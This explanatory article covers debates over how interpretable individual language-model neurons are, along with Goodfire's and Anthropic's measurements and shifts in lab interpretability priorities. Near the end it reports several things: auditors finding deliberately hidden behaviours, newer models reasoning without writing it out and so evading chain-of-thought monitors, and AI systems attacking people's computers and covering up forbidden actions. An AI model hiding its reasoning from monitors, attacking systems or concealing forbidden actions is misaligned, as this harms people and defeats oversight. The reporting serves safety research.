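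Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. An automated tool reported that this neuron also had unrelated functions, but in many of those texts the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding words. He almost left the overall figure out of the essay, but included it because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

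Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring the company or partnering with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

Goodfire published its technical results on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The Qwen model also has one shared expert per layer that processes every token.

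In each layer, the experts that the router picks for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations, about 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9%.

If the loss started at 2, removing more than nine tenths of the activations would have raised it to only 2.058. The model would typically have given the right token a probability of about 12.8% instead of 13.5%.

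Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, had argued that such percentages are misleading for judging sparse autoencoders. Improvements get harder as the loss falls, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. He proposed asking how much computation it would take to train a model with the same loss. Inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model usually raised its loss to that of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computation.

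If doubling the training computation lowered the loss by 3%, for example, the pruned model, whose loss rose by 2.9%, would predict about as well as a model trained with half the computation. Nanda agreed with Bushnaq in principle but pointed out that the right conversion from loss to computation is hard to find for a given model.

Tigges and colleagues measured one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) reversed the question and asked how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The models had 270 million to 35 billion weights. Six used experts, and the other 17 were dense, meaning that every neuron is available for every token.

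In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. For Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total, so it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

| Dense family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
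| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For anyone who wants to understand a prediction, the number of neurons involved matters more than their share of the total. At one minute per neuron, someone working full time would need more than two years to look at the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' circuit of 200 neurons, because that circuit only had to choose between two forms of a verb, while the 286,000 neurons preserve the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary.

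The group also questioned the 7.8% figure. Goodfire had left the shared expert untouched, so all of its neurons stayed on. With those neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed to keep 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

Experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If the router sends an expert only a few kinds of word, every neuron in that expert will fire only on those words. In two other models, the group replaced the router's sorting with an ordinary clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those two models must therefore come from sorting the tokens. The group hadn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, whose router depends much less on which token it is given.

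### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

Tigges and colleagues judged neurons by their connections as well as by the texts that activate them. They traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons it affected, then grouped cases with similar connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect on the model. One neuron usually associated with Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

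They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions, and gave only the descriptions to another model. That model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages in which a neuron fired. This is a fairly easy test because, as Huang and colleagues had shown for GPT-2, random text seldom reveals that a description is slightly wrong.

The other tests were harder. The model had to predict from the description how strongly a neuron would fire at each token where it was highly active. When the researchers removed the neuron and substituted the predicted values, the predictions repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The model could also use the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were badly wrong.

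All of this concerns strong activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3% for each neuron. Bricken and colleagues had warned that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by the texts that activate them most. Goodfire answers that the weaker activations hardly affect the output. How convincing this is depends on how serious one considers a 2.9% rise in loss.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied neurons through their outputs. They used the Jacobian lens, which turns internal states into lists of words, to read the fixed vectors that neurons add to the residual stream.

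One neuron in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct fired on a question about a password-cracking program and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron added "John". An existing automated description of the neuron, based on the texts that activate it, did not mention the name.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They counted the times a neuron fired, whereas Cammarata counted poles, so the two figures measure different things. The "John" neuron also counts as clean by their measure, even though its label does not explain why a question about passwords activates it.

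Shone and Dunlap also tested an old worry that layers use different codes, which would make it hard to connect a neuron in one layer with a neuron in another. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of the neurons involved stood for concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

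Their readings can be no more accurate than the lens. A month earlier, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions in a text distorts the lens, and introduced a corrected version.

A second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether readable neurons are useful. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind's team had found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders also did worse than trained classifiers. Steering a model's behaviour with the neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

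They were most informative when the researchers compared a model before and after further training. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. It also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Some readers greeted Cammarata's essay as a major moment in the history of science, but specialists were less enthusiastic. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models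 and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall situation.

Potts made his criticism in October, before Goodfire and Anthropic published their tests. Those tests measured part of what had been a hunch. They did much less to explain what a model does with hundreds of thousands of neurons at once, which is the harder problem. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

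The "John" neuron shows how much the possible measures of understanding differ. It is easy to name because it adds "John". Predicting when it will fire is harder, because that requires knowing that it responds to certain questions about passwords and to certain questions about the Bible. Explaining the model's answer would also require finding out how the model recognised the question, which attention heads carried the information to the last position, and what all the other active neurons contributed. Cammarata's 90% measures something close to naming, Tigges and colleagues' 73% measures prediction one neuron at a time, and Hilton's figure is about the inner workings as a whole.

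The more neurons an explanation needs, the more likely it is to contain an error. Suppose each label has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, and an explanation fails if any label in it is wrong. An explanation with 10 neurons then has a 35% chance of being right (0.9¹⁰), and one with 88 neurons has a chance of just under 0.01%. Real explanations are less fragile, because a slightly wrong label often does little harm, but a prediction can involve far more than 88 neurons.

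Labels also do not describe how neurons are connected. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which form nearly 900 billion pairs. Most pairs probably have no important connection, but a complete set of labels would not show which ones do. It also would not cover the attention heads.

Bushnaq's way of counting can produce a tiny percentage too. If researchers turned everything they understood about a model into a program, the program's loss might be 50% higher than the model's. If each doubling of training computation lowers the loss by 3%, a model trained with a ten-thousandth of the original computation would match the program. Researchers could then say that the program captured two thirds of the model's performance, measured by loss, or 0.01% of it, measured by training computation. The press summary includes no calculation for Hilton's figure, so the figure is best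 read as an expert's judgement that nearly everything remains to be explained.

The 90% figure has a clearer meaning, but it comes from preliminary audits by someone with a stake in the result. At the end of November, inneratom-ai was still preparing a study to test it.

Another objection concerns which texts researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum user testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but compared it with the aims that Elhage and colleagues had given for such research in 2021, which were to explain unexpected harmful behaviour and perhaps to anticipate it. Such behaviour appears in unusual situations, so a method that accounts for neurons on typical text may fail where people need it most. The tests also used open models, and outsiders can't tell how far the results apply to leading laboratories' unpublished designs.

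### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them down into readable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had moved far from that goal over the past year. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and studies how models think and generalise at several levels of detail, not only individual components.

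Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change earlier. In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could work on directly, and were using experiments to check their progress.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that people may soon learn less from what a model writes. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs of trouble. This works only if the reasoning that matters appears in the text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore wants better methods for inspecting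 a model's internal activations directly, and wants developers to use them.

The team also has more misbehaviour to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the situation led to its decision, and Lindsey considers them natural questions for interpretability. These questions are narrower than the team's old goal, because an investigator can sometimes explain one action without understanding the rest of the network.

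These reasons are about urgency, and none of them implies that a full understanding is impossible. But the two company teams best known for trying to reverse-engineer language models now both prioritize other work, while Goodfire argues that the original task is easier than anyone thought.
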